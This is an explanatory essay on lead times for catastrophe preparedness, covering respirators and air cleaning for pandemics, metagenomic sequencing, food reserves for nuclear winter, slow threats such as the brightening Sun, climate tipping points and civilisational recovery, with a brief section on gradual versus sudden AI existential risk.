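Patel and colleagues prefer the elastomeric half-mask, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters. Many of these masks have a valve that lets out unfiltered breath, so planners would have to choose models without one. In simulated work, some half-masks reached an average inward factor of 200, and the team assumes a valveless version would do as well outward. To reach 100,000 (200 × 200 × 2.5), each workplace would also need air cleaning equal to 2.5 air changes an hour.

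Gopal and colleagues argue that, without individual fitting, most users of these masks would get less than a tenfold reduction, and that nobody could fit so many workers. Tight masks also cause headaches and skin trouble in most people who wear them for long periods. Gopal and colleagues would rather give workers powered devices that need no fitting and blow clean air into a space around the face. But existing models are expensive and noisy, so better ones would have to be designed before anyone could stock them.

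The disagreement matters a lot because the protection factors multiply. If the masks gave a factor of 10 in each direction, the condition would require 1,000 air changes an hour, far more than a portable air cleaner could provide. US regulators rate half-masks at 10, but as a low-end figure that most properly fitted wearers should exceed. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that some models fit most people at the first attempt, though they would still prefer to test everyone.

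Researchers could settle much of this now by giving masks to untrained workers and measuring the leaks. Patel and colleagues recommend such a test in their three-to-five-year plan, but not in their one-year plan. It would be better to run it before any large purchase, because a small trial costs little and could show whether hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of masks would work.

The price of the masks depends on how quickly the government buys them. Patel and colleagues estimate $50 a mask, or $800 million for 16 million workers, if it buys them all within a year, because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. If it spread the purchases over three to five years, the price would fall to about $25 each, or $400 million. Gopal and colleagues set a target price of around $200 for powered devices, at which 16 million would cost $3.2 billion.

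Respirators also expire in storage, filters typically after two to five years and facepieces after five to ten, so a stockpile needs repeated purchases. Those orders help sustain factories that might otherwise close between emergencies.

Only some workers need respirators on the first day. Gopal and colleagues separate primary essential workers, without whom society breaks down at once, from secondary ones, who repair machines and make parts. Secondary workers become essential after weeks or months, as spare parts run out. A government could therefore store respirators for primary workers, including the people who make respirators, and produce the rest after the alarm. Storing more spare parts would give factories more time to make the remaining respirators. The country would still need its own factories and materials, because trade might stop.

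Work schedules can reduce the number further. People who never share a room and who enter only rooms that have been empty for four to six hours should not need this equipment.

### Why a full warehouse is not enough

As of 2025, Patel and colleagues had found no evidence that the United States held enough valveless half-masks. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal medical reserve, ran a pilot programme to buy and distribute some in 2021, but public information does not show whether it still has any. Swett and Patel, in *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, attribute part of the wider problem to rules that reserve some of the country's biodefence resources mainly for drugs and vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that federal agencies, and organisations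 that receive federal preparedness money, keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee.

Storing the masks near the workers could avoid some of the trouble the United States had in 2020. To use the federal stockpile, a state has to request supplies, the federal government has to approve the request, and the state then has to distribute the supplies. Patel and colleagues report that COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in the stockpile and a delay between requests and supplies reaching the front line, but they don't say how long the delay was. If infections doubled every three days, they would grow about 25-fold during a two-week delay.

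The lead time of a stored respirator therefore ends when a worker is wearing it properly. Before that, someone has to decide who gets one, deliver it, and check the fit. Patel and colleagues recommend buying enough equipment to fit-test all 16 million workers within a week, and supplying distribution workers first, because nobody else will get a mask without them. Gopal and colleagues recommend up-to-date lists of essential workers and delivery contracts signed in advance. Selling the oldest stock before it expires would also test the delivery channels.

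Patel and colleagues also suggest a trial in which some fairly isolated military bases use masks, air cleaning and strict rules, and others don't. If colds and flu still spread on the protected bases, the system has failed, but even if they don't, it might fail against a more contagious disease. Passing a drill is therefore weaker evidence than failing one, though it is still better than having only an inventory.

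A country with too few respirators can still plan for a pandemic. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends planning how to collect unused equipment from private companies, change shifts, and house vital workers safely at their workplaces. These measures don't require a large stock of new masks, but they would be hard to organise during an outbreak without a plan. On-site housing, for instance, requires an agreed place to sleep and workers willing to stay there.

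### Cleaner air before anyone knows

Patel and colleagues estimate that 10 million portable air cleaners could provide the 2.5 air changes an hour in vital workplaces. That would cost about $1 billion if done within a year, or half as much if spread over three to five years. Their estimate uses the measured performance of a makeshift unit, built from a box fan and filters for about $70, that delivered 1,200 cubic metres of clean air an hour. Air cleaners are easier to improvise than respirators, so a government could leave some assembly until after an alarm if it had enough fans and filters within reach.

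Ultraviolet lamps take longer to install. In the 1940s, lamps mounted high in school classrooms helped to suppress tuberculosis, but were much less effective where children also shared buses without lamps. Newer lamps use a shorter wavelength that appears to be much safer for skin and eyes. Gopal and colleagues report that this light can inactivate 90 per cent of airborne viruses within a minute at levels currently permitted in North American workplaces. They want more research on whether brighter light is safe. *Protecting against vital worker shortages* describes germicidal ultraviolet light as almost nonexistent in workplaces.

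Installed lamps and ventilation are especially useful in a stealth pandemic because they work before anyone detects the disease and protect people who don't believe in it. They can't replace detection, though, because people would still infect one another at close range, and Patel and colleagues doubt that air cleaning alone would be reliable in the worst cases.

### Early warning for a disease with few symptoms

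An ordinary laboratory test looks for genetic material chosen in advance, so it may miss a new pathogen. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads genetic fragments of every kind in a sample, such as sewage or nasal swabs. Software can then search for an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each day, since anything that causes a pandemic has to infect more and more people.

Patel and colleagues designed a system to detect a silent pandemic in which infections double every 1.6 days and half of Americans are infected by day 44. The system would detect the disease when about 1 per cent of the population was infected, nine days before half were. In those nine days, officials would have to confirm the threat, impose restrictions and distribute equipment, and nobody could build up a stock of respirators that quickly.

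The system also has to be running before the outbreak starts. Patel and colleagues estimate that sequencing nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers a day would cost about $129 million a year, and sequencing waste from aircraft at ten airports would cost $131 million. These estimates are rough, and the numbers of sequences in the report's summary differ from those in its calculations.

By their formula, detecting a disease at a tenth of the prevalence takes ten times as much sequencing. If costs rose in proportion, airport sequencing would cost about $1.3 billion a year. That would give only five more days of warning for a disease with a doubling time of 1.6 days, but 33 more for one with a doubling time of ten days. Very sensitive detection is therefore much easier to justify for diseases that spread slowly.

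A later RAND model supports this. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) simulated the use of continuous environmental sampling, wearable sensors and tests on people with symptoms to find a new disease in a deployed military population. Environmental sampling found it earliest, but its lead shrank when the disease was highly transmissible or when most infected people had symptoms. Sequencing therefore has more to offer against a stealth pandemic than against a wildfire one, in which sick patients would reveal the outbreak.

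Existing systems are growing but remain small. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US early-warning project, reported in April 2025 that it had received $3.03 million to expand to three large sequencing runs a week. In March 2026 the project, by then called SecureBio Detection, put the public wastewater data from its network at 1.3 trillion sequences. That is most of the public data of this kind, but the airport system would produce as much in about two weeks, at the 90 billion sequences a day that Patel and colleagues calculated.

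More sequencing may not be enough to detect a virus if the sample contains too much material from other microbes. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) notes that this background material can matter more than which people are sampled. The amount of it is an important uncertainty in the cost estimates, which assume that viral material makes up about as large a share of aircraft waste as of city sewage.

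An alarm from such a system would show that something was spreading, but perhaps not whether it was harmful. Gopal and colleagues recommend that respected scientists and doctors be recruited in advance to assess the evidence within days. Governments should also arrange funding and legal permission beforehand to test and examine people who may be infected. Otherwise the delay in deciding what to do could use up the nine days, especially when nobody is in hospital and politicians are reluctant to order costly restrictions.

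Treatments are needed later, so researchers can start developing them after detection. Gopal and colleagues hope for drugs that control the infection, as antiretroviral drugs do for HIV. Effective combinations of those drugs, however, arrived about fifteen years after doctors first reported AIDS. Research is faster now, but a year may still be too short. The preparation needed is modest, because the United States has fewer than 200,000 biomedical scientists, and protecting their laboratories would take far fewer respirators than protecting 16 million vital workers.

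### Splitting a safeguard into parts

Almost every safeguard against a pandemic has some parts that can wait and others that can't:

| Safeguard | Have ready before the alarm | Plan and test | Leave until after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Respirators for primary workers; factories and materials | Worker lists, fitting and delivery | Respirators for others |
| Cleaner air | Lamps, ventilation, fans and filters | Which workplaces come first | Assembly of makeshift units |
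| Sequencing | The whole system, running daily | Who assesses an alarm and who acts | A specific test for the new disease |
| Vaccines | Factories, trial sites and funding | Distribution | The vaccine itself |
| Treatments | Laboratories and protection for researchers | Emergency grants and trials | Drugs for the new disease |

The general rule is to prepare the part of a safeguard with the longest lead time in advance, and to leave the rest until the warning comes if people can finish it in the usable warning time. When people can prepare the parts at the same time, the safeguard is ready when the slowest part is. If they prepare that part in advance, the safeguard is ready when the next slowest part is. When one part has to follow another, their lead times add up.

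Suppose (the numbers are invented) that buying respirators takes twelve months, listing the workers who need them takes three months, and arranging delivery takes two weeks. Officials need two weeks to decide, and can then do all three at the same time. With four months of usable warning, they must buy the respirators beforehand but can leave the list and the delivery until the alarm. With only 49 days, they need the list beforehand too. The list would cost very little compared with the respirators, but without it drivers would not know where to deliver them.

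## Working out how large a reserve must be

Stored food can keep people alive while sunlight is blocked, much as stored respirators can protect them until a vaccine arrives. A nuclear war, a supereruption or a large impact could fill the upper atmosphere with particles within weeks and keep harvests low for years. In the extreme nuclear case that modellers use, 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. According to Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, croplands would then be about 16°C colder by the end of the second year, and the winter could last 10 to 15 years. People could not build a new food industry before the first harvest failed, but they could build one while living on stored food. The size of the reserve they need depends on how long that would take.

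### What a store can and cannot do

Turyshev's recovery condition for settlements in space also applies to food. Before the stores run out, governments would have to recognise that harvests will fail, limit the loss (for example by no longer giving grain to cattle), and bring enough new food into production. The time the stores last is

endurance = (stock − unusable stock) ÷ deficit per month

Suppose a country stores 12 months of food and still grows 40 per cent of what it needs. It can use only 10 months of the stored food, because the rest is always moving through ports and mills. Each month it draws 0.6 months' worth from the stores, so they last 10 ÷ 0.6, or nearly 17 months.

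Turyshev also points out that a finite store can cover a temporary deficit but not a permanent one. If the country's output recovers to only 90 per cent of need, it will still fall short by more than a month's food every year, so a larger store would only postpone the famine.

The country must also refill the store before the next interruption. In one of Turyshev's examples, a settlement's wastewater plant is out of action for ten days in every 35. It has to treat 35 days of waste in the other 25, so it needs 35 ÷ 25 = 1.4 times the normal capacity. A country that has emptied a six-month food store and then produces 110 per cent of the food it needs would take five years to refill it.

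### Calculating the stock

The stock needed depends on the share of need that people can no longer produce (*d*), the delay before output starts to recover (*L*), and the time the recovery then takes (*T*). During the delay, the shortfall is *d* every month. If output then rises in a straight line, the average shortfall during the recovery is half of *d*. So

stock = d × (L + T/2)

If output falls to 40 per cent of need and immediately starts to recover, rising steadily to full need over 12 months, the stock must cover 0.6 × 12/2 = 3.6 months of consumption. A six-month delay before the recovery starts adds another 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months. A pilot plant or a tested plan that removes the delay therefore halves the required stock.

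| Case | Stock needed, in months of consumption |
|---|---|
| Output at 40% of need, six-month delay, 12-month recovery | 7.2 |
| The same, without the delay | 3.6 |
| The same as the first, but the recovery takes six months | 5.4 |
| The same as the first, but output falls only to 70% of need | 3.6 |
| The same as the first, but all the new output arrives at the end | 10.8 |

A month of delay uses up as much stored food as two months of recovery. It may be optimistic to assume that production rises in a straight line, though, because a factory produces nothing until it is finished. If builders start and finish all the factories together, people live on stores for the full 18 months. Farming may not recover smoothly either. As the soot clears, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground through a damaged ozone layer, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet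 Radiation* (2026) warns that this could put crops under new stress. Few studies have examined how large the effect would be.

Waiting for the sky to clear would require far more food. If output from ordinary farming took ten years to rise steadily from 40 to 100 per cent of need, the stock would have to hold 36 months of consumption (0.6 × 120/2).

### How far harvests would fall

Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, simulated six major crops at three levels of soot, assuming farmers plant what they plant now. The food shortfall depends on both those losses and how much food people can spare, and people grow far more than they eat. According to the figures in Rivers and colleagues' model, crops in 2020 provided about 5,500 kilocalories per person per day, against a minimum need of 2,100. Roughly half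 of those crop calories went to livestock and biofuel.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Fall in crop output in the worst year | What is left, as a share of minimum need |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million tonnes | 23% | About 200% |
| 47 million tonnes | 53% | About 120% |
| 150 million tonnes | 85% | About 40% |

The right-hand column is a rough calculation that applies the losses to all crops, assumes the whole harvest goes to people and ignores waste. On that basis, the world as a whole would run short only in the extreme case.

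Many people could still starve in the milder cases. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling in which over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The lower figure comes from wars that produce 37 to 47 million tonnes of soot, so it depends heavily on how people use and share the remaining food. The modellers assumed that countries stop trading food, keep giving half of their feed grain to animals, and use up their stocks in the first year.

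Farmers could reduce the losses by changing what they grow. Blouin and colleagues found that mild cooling favours more rice and maize, while severe cooling calls for cold-tolerant crops such as rapeseed. In the extreme case, the switch could double output, raising it from about 40 to about 80 per cent of need by the same rough calculation. That would save many lives but not prevent famine. Farmers would have to choose their crops before anyone knew how cold the coming years would be. They would also need suitable seed, which is one reason to keep seed vaults.

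### How much food is already in store

Rivers and colleagues estimate that world food stocks at the start of May would feed everyone for about 12 months at 2,100 kilocalories a day, before accounting for waste. Their count includes grain, sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oils held in commercial and government stores.

Official figures look much smaller. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization expects cereal stocks of 947 million tonnes at the end of the 2026–27 season, according to Rural Voice's *FAO Cuts 2026 Global Cereal Output Forecast by 3.4 MT*. That is 31.6 per cent of a year's use, or less than four months' supply, but "use" includes animal feed and fuel. At about 3.5 million kilocalories a tonne, the same grain would feed 8.3 billion people for about six months on the minimum ration. Some of the remaining difference comes from other foods, and some from timing, because end-of-season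 figures count each country's stocks just before its next harvest, when they are lowest.

Some countries hold much more than others. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, estimates that the United States could feed itself from stores for 21 to 22 months if all its crops died in September, and for almost 70 months if they died in December, after the maize and soy harvests. Both figures assume strict rationing, much less waste, and no grain used for feed or fuel. Planners should use the September figure, because they can't choose when the disaster comes.

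### How quickly other foods could expand

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the research organisation behind Rivers and colleagues' model, studies *resilient foods*, which people could still produce in a colder and darker climate. The model makes these assumptions about them:

| Food | Wait before expansion starts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | 1 month | People can safely get only about a tenth of their calories from it |
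| Greenhouse crops | 2 months | Builders cover at most 190 million hectares, about 13% of cropland |
| Sugar from wood | 2 months | It requires converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills |
| Protein from gas-fed microbes | 2 months | It requires new factories, and building them stops after month 33 |
| Relocated crops | 10 months, until harvests change | Farmers need seed, fertiliser and experience with new crops |

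These waits are assumptions that nobody has tested at scale. They also depend on someone spending $30 million to $300 million on research, demonstration plants and plans before the disaster. Without that work, the waits would probably be longer.

A shortage of one seemingly minor material can delay the whole expansion. The seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times 2016 output. Rivers and colleagues think the world makes enough of the raw plastic, but factories would have to twist it into rope.

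The model then calculates how many people could eat in the worst month of the extreme nuclear winter, if those who eat get 2,100 kilocalories a day and everyone else gets nothing.

| Measures, each added to those above it | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Not given |
| Less waste; biofuel crops go to people after 6 months and feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing; people come before animals and fuel | 51% | 69% |
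| All five resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

About as many people could eat with trade but no resilient foods (69 per cent) as with resilient foods but no trade (68 per cent). Even with normal 2020 harvests, ending food trade would leave 6 per cent of people unfed. Governments restricted food exports during much smaller crises in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022, so a cautious planner should start from the figures without trade. Some islands might cope alone, and *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could do so.

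Rationing in this model means saving stored food for the coldest years. Without it, people use up the stores in the first 12 months. The resilient foods then add 11 percentage points in the no-trade case instead of 17, so new food sources help more when a reserve feeds people until those sources are available.

All these percentages are upper limits. The model finds the best possible use of the food available each month, counts only calories, and leaves out bomb damage, hoarding, continued fighting and the loss of trade in fertiliser and fuel. ALLFED researchers also produced the crop study by Blouin and colleagues, so the model and that study are not independent checks on each other.

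Richards's work is closer to an independent check, although Rivers and colleagues thank Richards for advice. Richards asks whether the United States could survive without trade if every crop died at once but industry stayed intact. The most promising food is bacteria grown on natural gas, which companies already sell as animal feed. Feeding the whole country this way would take about 16 per cent of its annual gas production, 6 per cent of its electricity and factories costing $530 billion. Indoor farms could not do the same, because their lamps alone would use almost seven times the electricity the country generates.

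Richards concludes that builders could probably finish the factories before the September stocks ran out, but with little room for error and perhaps only if engineers had drawn up the plans beforehand. When agriculture produces nothing, *d* is 1, and each month of delay uses up one of the 21 or 22 months' worth of stocks. The bacteria also don't provide complete nutrition, so the country would have to increase production of some other foods or supplements at the same time.

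### The dispute over soot

The 150-million-tonne case may be far too severe. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts the famine estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect fires to produce and spread less soot. The severity depends largely on how high the smoke rises, because rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. To predict the height, modellers need to know how much material in a modern city would burn and whether separate fires would merge into a firestorm.

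*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the National Academies' review of the evidence for the US Congress, did not settle the dispute. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any particular war. It found substantial uncertainty at every step from the explosions to the effects on society, especially about the fires and how people would behave. Because each step depends on the one before, the uncertainty accumulates. The committee also found major gaps in what is known about how sudden cooling would affect crops. It wants several teams to run the same scenarios and compare their results.

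The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while the 150-million-tonne case assumes 4,400 explosions over cities, which is a reason to treat the extreme case as a stress test rather than a forecast. It still can't be ruled out, because the committee acknowledges that a war could involve considerably more warheads than its scenarios do, and the amount of soot depends on the targets as well as the number of weapons.

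Smaller soot estimates would weaken the case for a reserve but not remove it, because eruptions and impacts can also block sunlight. Rivers and colleagues cite yearly chances of about 1 in 10,000 for a supereruption and 1 in a million for a large impact. Their figure for nuclear war, about 1 in 100, is more uncertain, and not every nuclear war would cause a severe winter. A volcanic winter would probably be shorter than a nuclear one because soot from firestorms rises higher. A store large enough for the extreme nuclear case should therefore also be enough for an eruption that cools the Earth as much.

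### Buying grain or buying time

In the worked example, removing a six-month delay saves 3.6 months of consumption. For the whole world, that is about 540 million tonnes of grain, or more than half of present cereal stocks. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $135 billion, excluding storage, and buying it quickly would raise food prices. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the research, pilot plants and plans would cost at most $300 million. If these preparations shortened the delay by only one week, they would still save about $5 billion worth of grain.

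That comparison strongly favours preparation, but only for places that already have enough food to last until the new sources start. World stocks of 12 months would cover the 7.2 months in the example if governments rationed and shared them. A country that depends on imports and holds little grain can't count on receiving a share. In the no-trade simulations, Nigeria runs short within the first six months, partly because its own stocks are small, and the resilient foods arrive too late to help much. Such countries need more grain in store first, because a pilot plant can't feed them while full-scale plants are being built.

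## Using the time when a threat is slow

When something blocks the sunlight, planners have only until the food stores run out. A threat that develops over decades gives them much longer. They can use that time to learn more before committing most of the money, though it is hard to know when to stop waiting.

### The latest start that still works

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a threat will arrive between year 30 and year 60, that every date in that period is equally likely, and that a backup takes 25 years to build. If builders start in year *s*, the backup is ready in year *s* + 25. For any start between year 5 and year 35, the chance that it is ready in time is

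chance = (60 − (*s* + 25)) ÷ 30 = (35 − *s*) ÷ 30

| Start | Chance of being ready, 25-year lead time | Chance of being ready, 15-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Year 10 | 83% | 100% |
| Year 20 | 50% | 83% |
| Year 30 | 17% | 50% |
| Year 35 | 0% | 33% |

Waiting until year 5 to start doesn't reduce the chance of being ready in time, but each further year of delay lowers it by 3.3 percentage points. A planner who counts back 25 years from the average arrival date, year 45, will start in year 20 and be too late half the time.

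Shortening the lead time to 15 years moves the last safe start from year 5 to year 15. An even spread of dates suits a threat whose timing is largely unknown. If later dates are more likely, a late start is less dangerous than the table suggests.

### What waiting buys and what it costs

Waiting is useful if people learn something in the meantime. They may find that the threat isn't real, or that their plan doesn't work. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), an official assessment of long-term threats, suggests that organisations consider testing a measure on a small scale first, and that they list what they should begin closing down as well as what they should start.

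Suppose there is one chance in ten that the threat in the example is real, and that research will settle the question by year 10. If a government waits until then, it saves the whole cost of the backup in the nine cases out of ten in which there is no threat. In the tenth case it starts five years late, and the chance of being ready falls by a sixth. Let *C* be the cost of the backup and *L* the loss it would prevent. Waiting is the better choice if

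0.9 × *C* > 0.1 × (1/6) × *L*

To prevent a loss of $1 trillion, the government should start in year 5 if the backup costs less than about $19 billion, and otherwise wait.

The government can do much better by building in stages. Suppose design and a pilot take the first five of the 25 years but only 5 per cent of the money. It can start them in year 5 and decide about the rest in year 10, when the research is finished. If the threat turns out not to be real, the government has wasted only 5 per cent of the cost. With this plan, an early start is worthwhile for any backup that costs less than about $370 billion, twenty times the previous limit.

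The result depends heavily on the odds. If the threat has a one in 10,000 chance of being real, the limit for the staged plan falls to about $330 million. The calculation also assumes that the government will cancel the project if the evidence no longer supports it, which may be difficult once the pilot employs people. For an existential catastrophe, nobody can put a credible figure on *L*, but any very large figure favours an early start unless the threat is extremely unlikely.

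Better technology can also reduce the delay caused by starting late. If it cuts the lead time from 25 years to 15 over ten years, a project that starts in year 15 is ready in year 30, just like one that started in year 5. But lead times would have to fall by a full year every year for waiting to cause no delay, which is a lot to expect of a project that involves digging tunnels or training farmers.

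### Why the time goes unused

Some of the time passes before anyone knows about the threat, as happened with fossil fuels. If people in the example don't recognise the threat until year 12 and start preparing at once, they have a 77 per cent chance of being ready.

Even after people recognise a slow threat, there may be no event that makes them act. In the example, nothing visible happens in year 5. If each government serves five years and leaves the project to the next one, each lost term lowers the chance of being ready by 17 percentage points. After three terms the chance has fallen to a half, though no government has made a decision that looked reckless. One remedy is to set a start date or a measurable threshold in advance, and to let the first stage go ahead unless someone cancels it.

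The people who pay are often not the people who benefit. A 50-year-old who pays for the backup in year 5 will be 75 when it opens and 90 at the average date of the threat. Making part of the project useful sooner can attract support from people who would not pay for a distant benefit, though they may build the profitable part and then stop. The UK Government lists additional benefits of acting on the risks it covers, such as lower health costs and better energy security in the case of climate change.

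The ability to respond can also decline. If experienced engineers retire without replacements and the lead time in the example grows from 25 years to 30, the last safe start moves from year 5 to year 0. International cooperation can weaken too. When the UK Government mapped the links between its long-term risks, challenges to international institutions had the largest number of direct effects on other risks, because countries that can't coordinate find it harder to deal with climate change, terrorism or new technologies. The map only counts links, so it can't show which effects are largest, but it gives planners a reason to repair the means of response before they need them.

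### The brightening Sun

The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and in about a billion years it will make the Earth's surface too hot for life. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, July 2026) uses that figure, although in its own simulation the Earth remains in the habitable zone for 1.7 billion years. The paper compares the energy a civilisation would need to leave with the energy it would need to stay.

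Migration would mean moving 10 billion people to another star at a tenth of the speed of light, in ships with a total mass of 10¹⁶ kilograms. Accelerating and then slowing the ships would take about 10³¹ joules, or roughly 10 billion years of humanity's present energy production. If people stayed, they would block out the Sun and replace its light with energy from fusion reactors floating in the atmosphere of a giant planet such as Jupiter. That would take 5.4 × 10³⁴ joules over 10 billion years, about 5,400 times as much as one migration. The comparison covers 10 billion years because migrants to a young star like the Sun would have to move again after about that long.

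Harry nevertheless favours staying, partly because it spreads the energy use over time. The ships might burn for as little as 36 days at each end of the journey, while the artificial sunlight needs 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At that rate, supplying the energy for the migration would take almost two million years. These are one author's rough estimates, and they depend on assumptions that could change by a large factor. For example, Harry assumes ten times the mass per passenger of the International Space Station. He mentions that a civilisation might send embryos or genetic code instead, which would need far lighter ships but leave most people behind.

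No one has to choose soon. Harry estimates that self-replicating machines could make the cable for a giant sunshade in about 50 years. Even if it took a million times as long, builders could wait another 950 million years before starting. People have no reason to start building now, and it makes sense to deal first with threats that could end civilisation long before then.

A response to a slow threat can also create a sudden one. Harry reviews a plan by Korycansky and colleagues to move the Earth away from the Sun by sending a large icy body past the Earth about once every 6,000 years, a million times in all. One error could make the body hit the Earth and destroy almost all life. For a smaller change of orbit, Harry would use a continuous stream of oxygen particles, which should do little harm if it hit the atmosphere. This splits the work into steps too small for any single mistake to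 be catastrophic.

The sunshade can't avoid this problem so easily. A civilisation would have hundreds of millions of years to build and test it, but if it failed in use, the unblocked Sun would kill the Earth's plants and animals within hours. Harry therefore proposes keeping two spares folded up on the Moon. A temporary one would hover over the Earth for up to a month while the permanent replacement moved into place. Both spares would have to exist before people first relied on the shade.

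### Chronic risks and abrupt steps

The UN definitions classify disasters by how quickly they emerge, while the UK Government classifies risks by the response they require. *Acute risks*, which are events severe enough to need an emergency response, go in the National Risk Register. *Chronic risks* are longer-term challenges that wear down the economy, communities, the way of life or national security. The government's 2025 analysis was its first assessment designed for medium- and long-term risks, and it covers 26 of them, including climate change, resistance to antibiotics and other antimicrobial drugs, and skills shortages.

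Chronic risks can make acute ones more likely or more severe, so a government that deals only with emergencies will face more of them. Climate change, for example, brings more floods and heatwaves, and drug resistance makes outbreaks of infectious disease worse.

Officials usually assess an acute risk by its probability and impact, but the UK Government considers this less effective for chronic risks, which are already under way and affect many systems at once. It assesses these using scenarios and maps of how risks influence one another. It recommends an exercise in which an organisation chooses several risks, imagines how they might combine, and works out the consequences 2 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 20 years ahead. The organisation then chooses its three most important measures and decides how to monitor them.

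This is useful for finding measures that help with several risks, but it doesn't show when to begin. The entries cover current evidence, weak points, possible measures and possible futures, but not lead times or latest start dates. The last step of the exercise also ends ten years before the earliest date in the worked example, though the guidance allows organisations to look further ahead. A planner could fix both problems by recording how long each measure takes, the earliest date people might need it, and the latest safe start date that follows from those two figures.

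Such dates are necessary for climate change because it may not stay gradual. The UK Government reports that the world has warmed by about 1.3°C since pre-industrial times and will probably reach 1.5°C in the early 2030s unless emissions fall rapidly. Its entry on climate change describes hazards that become more frequent with every increment of warming, but doesn't discuss *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which a small further change causes a large and rapid one. For example, even slow warming might set off an ice sheet retreat that nobody could stop.

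Planners should treat a possible abrupt change as a separate threat with its own deadline. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a coastal city needs 15 years to build sea defences. If the sea rises steadily, the city will need them in year 60 and can start in year 45. If an abrupt rise could come any time from year 30, it must start by year 15. The city may see only a steady rise until then, so a record of gradual change is weak evidence that it can wait.

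### Could an AI catastrophe build up slowly?

People who study existential risk from artificial intelligence also disagree about pace. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a *decisive* path, in which an abrupt large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, from an *accumulative* one. On the accumulative path, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment reinforce one another. She compares the build-up to that of greenhouse gases, because each emission does little harm by itself. She doesn't estimate how probable this path is. If it is real, the final shock might be small and come with little notice, so people would have to act in the years before it.

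Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a related process called *gradual disempowerment*. Economies, cultures and states respond to people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI steadily replaces human labour and judgement, that dependence weakens, and people could permanently lose influence over all three without any sudden takeover.

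The critique *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that slowness is a reason to worry less. Signs of a sudden takeover may come too late to act on, but people could study a gradual problem as it emerged and respond better than they could today, perhaps with help from AI. The critique therefore favors postponing much of the work. Waiting is reasonable if people keep their ability to respond, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they would be losing it. The safer plan is to protect that ability early, for example by keeping staff who can run essential services without AI, and to leave more specific measures until the problem is clearer.

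The critic also doubts that everyone would lose influence. People who own companies and other assets would still receive income from them, so power might instead become concentrated in a small group. In notes described as very rough, the critic guesses that if developers can make AI systems do what people intend, disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that developers had failed to control. This might not reassure most people, because the few who could still act would have less reason to act on everyone else's behalf.

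In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and conflicts that could slow it or change its direction. This is a good point, but resistance can fail. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social crisis before the technology arrives. If so, the threat could be sudden even if technical progress is gradual.

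### Would each recovery be harder than the last?

A civilisation that acts too late may collapse and later rebuild. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, argues that each attempt to rebuild would be harder because earlier civilisations take the most accessible resources. They burn fossil fuels and scatter metals and phosphorus so thinly that collecting them again takes much more energy.

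Arepo models the dangerous period between the day a civilisation can destroy itself and the day it can settle other stars. Let *r* be the yearly chance of collapse and *N* the years the first civilisation needs to get through the period. Each collapse multiplies that time by a friction factor *f*. The chance that civilisation number *k* gets through at its first attempt is then

chance = (1 − *r*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k* − 1))

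For the present civilisation, Arepo starts the period in 1945 and subtracts the 80 years already survived. With *r* = 0.3 per cent and *N* = 155 years, two of Arepo's illustrative guesses, the formula gives:

| Civilisation | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| The present one, with 75 years left | 80% |
| The next one, without depletion (*f* = 1) | 63% |
| The next one, *f* = 1.4 | 52% |
| The next one, *f* = 4 | 16% |

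The row without depletion isn't in Arepo's tables, but it helps to test the argument. With a friction of 1.4, the chance falls by 28 points from the present 80 per cent. The next civilisation would lose 17 of those points even with untouched resources, because it would have to live through the first 80 dangerous years again. Depletion accounts for the other 11. With a friction of 4, depletion accounts for 47 of the 64 points lost. The argument therefore depends on the size of *f*, which Arepo admits is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude.

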